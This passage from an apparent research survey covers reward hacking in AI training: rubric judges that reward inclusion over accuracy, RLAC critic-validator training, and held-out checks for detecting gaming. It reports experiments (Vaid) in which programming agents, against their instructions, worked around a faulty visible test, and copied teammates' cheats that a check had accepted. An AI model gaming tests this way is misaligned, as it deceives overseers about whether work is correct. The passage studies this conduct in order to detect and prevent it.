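A better judge did not fix the rubrics' flaws. After a model received medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% went to checking for errors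 or unwanted content. This imbalance probably explains the results, but the researchers did not test that by training with rebalanced rubrics.

On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving. This supports the finding about weak judges but is less reassuring about strong ones, because HealthBench's rubrics also give 76% of their weight to things an answer should include. Each setting had only one training run.

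Other researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to game. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the agent doesn't keep optimising the same list. This may stop the agent from exploiting a particular criterion, but it can't add a penalty missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before training starts.

### What agents learn from each other's graded work

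Agents can also learn from feedback how an evaluator judges, and act on this without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one visible test that expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions prohibited working around the tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it worked around the tests to make the faulty one pass.

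When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In the team experiments, agents could read their teammates' earlier programs, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a cheating program labelled "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Just describing the check to agents had a large effect on cheating. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated when the instructions included a sentence saying that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. The second group had also been told that they were in a team, so the sentence wasn't the only difference between the groups, but they had no teammates' work to copy.

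Rejecting a cheat did little to stop agents from copying it. Most agents still copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and a note saying that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer replaced the automatic check and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat and its label still cheated.

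Vaid suggests that when a cheat is accepted, other agents learn that it is allowed and how to do it. Rejecting the cheat tells them it is not allowed, but they can still see how it was done. Honest programs also failed the automatic check's faulty test and were labeled "rejected", so the label did not show that cheating was any worse than honest work.

Warnings worked better before the check had accepted a cheat. When an honest agent named the faulty test and repeated the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the check had already accepted.

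The habit carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every task had a deliberately faulty test, so these figures don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

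The models' weights stayed fixed, so the experiments don't show what training on such records would do. Some training methods would routinely expose models to them, though. In SDPO, for example, a cheat that passed the check could become the self-teacher's sample solution.

### Confirming each objection

Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic (RLAC) deals with false objections by having an independent validator check them. The critic reads an answer and names one thing that is probably wrong with it. If the validator finds that the fault is real, the critic earns 1 and the model that wrote the answer earns 0. If not, the rewards are reversed.

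An answer $a$ is fully correct only if it passes every possible check $c$. If $R(a, c)$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, this means

$$\min_c R(a, c) = 1.$$

A perfect critic would always find a check that the answer fails, if there is one, so a single check would be enough. This saves a lot of work when each check is laborious. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies, and a validator compared the disputed facts with Wikipedia. The share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9% with 76,800 checks, while a method that checked every fact reached 86.7% with 438,949. The gain was small on programming, where the critic proposes a test that the code might fail. One model's average score rose from 55.1% to 56.6%, compared with 55.9% for training on a fixed set of tests.

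The validator is essential. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, a smaller model's biographies were 60.7% correct after training, compared with 61.9% before training and 81.7% with the full method. In the programming experiment, only about 40% of the critic's proposed tests exposed a real error, so without a validator most of its objections would have been false.

The critic also has to keep learning, as the work on stale critics showed. With a frozen critic, the share of proposed tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds. In the biography experiment, the model got a slightly higher share of facts right with a frozen critic (82.5%), but partly by writing less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts each instead of 21.6.

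A validator can reject a false objection, but it can't find a fault that the critic never mentions. It also needs reliable information that the critic lacks. On the eight-part machine, the record is enough to confirm that two tests overlapped, but not that the agent replaced the wrong part. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) adapted RLAC to questions about social behaviour in video clips, where no outside check was available. Its validator was a frozen copy of the original model and was given the same clip and transcript as the model it was checking. Such a validator can catch careless objections, but it is likely to miss the same errors as the model.

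### Keeping one check out of training

A trainer can detect gaming by comparing the training reward with a separate score that the agent never trains on. If the reward keeps rising while the separate score falls, the agent is probably exploiting the evaluator. *Rubric Dropout* points out that a judge that is too generous by a constant amount can't cause this divergence. For programming, Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, which would keep a cheat from being labelled "accepted". The hidden tests also have to be out of the agent's reach, a protection that T1's verifier lacked.

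Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. With the weak judge, this gap shrank and then levelled off or widened again, while with the strong judge it kept shrinking until the end of training. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The training reward gave no such warning with the weak judge, because it was still rising near the end. The gap can help researchers decide when to stop training, but it can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it measures only how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble those it writes with the rubric in its prompt.

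A separate check also becomes less independent each time a trainer uses it to choose between versions of a model, because part of the chosen version's score may come from a weakness in the check. The check can also be wrong. When Shen and colleagues reviewed the labels on their 90 code changes, they corrected 11. Eight acceptable changes had failed the stricter tests, and three unacceptable ones had passed.
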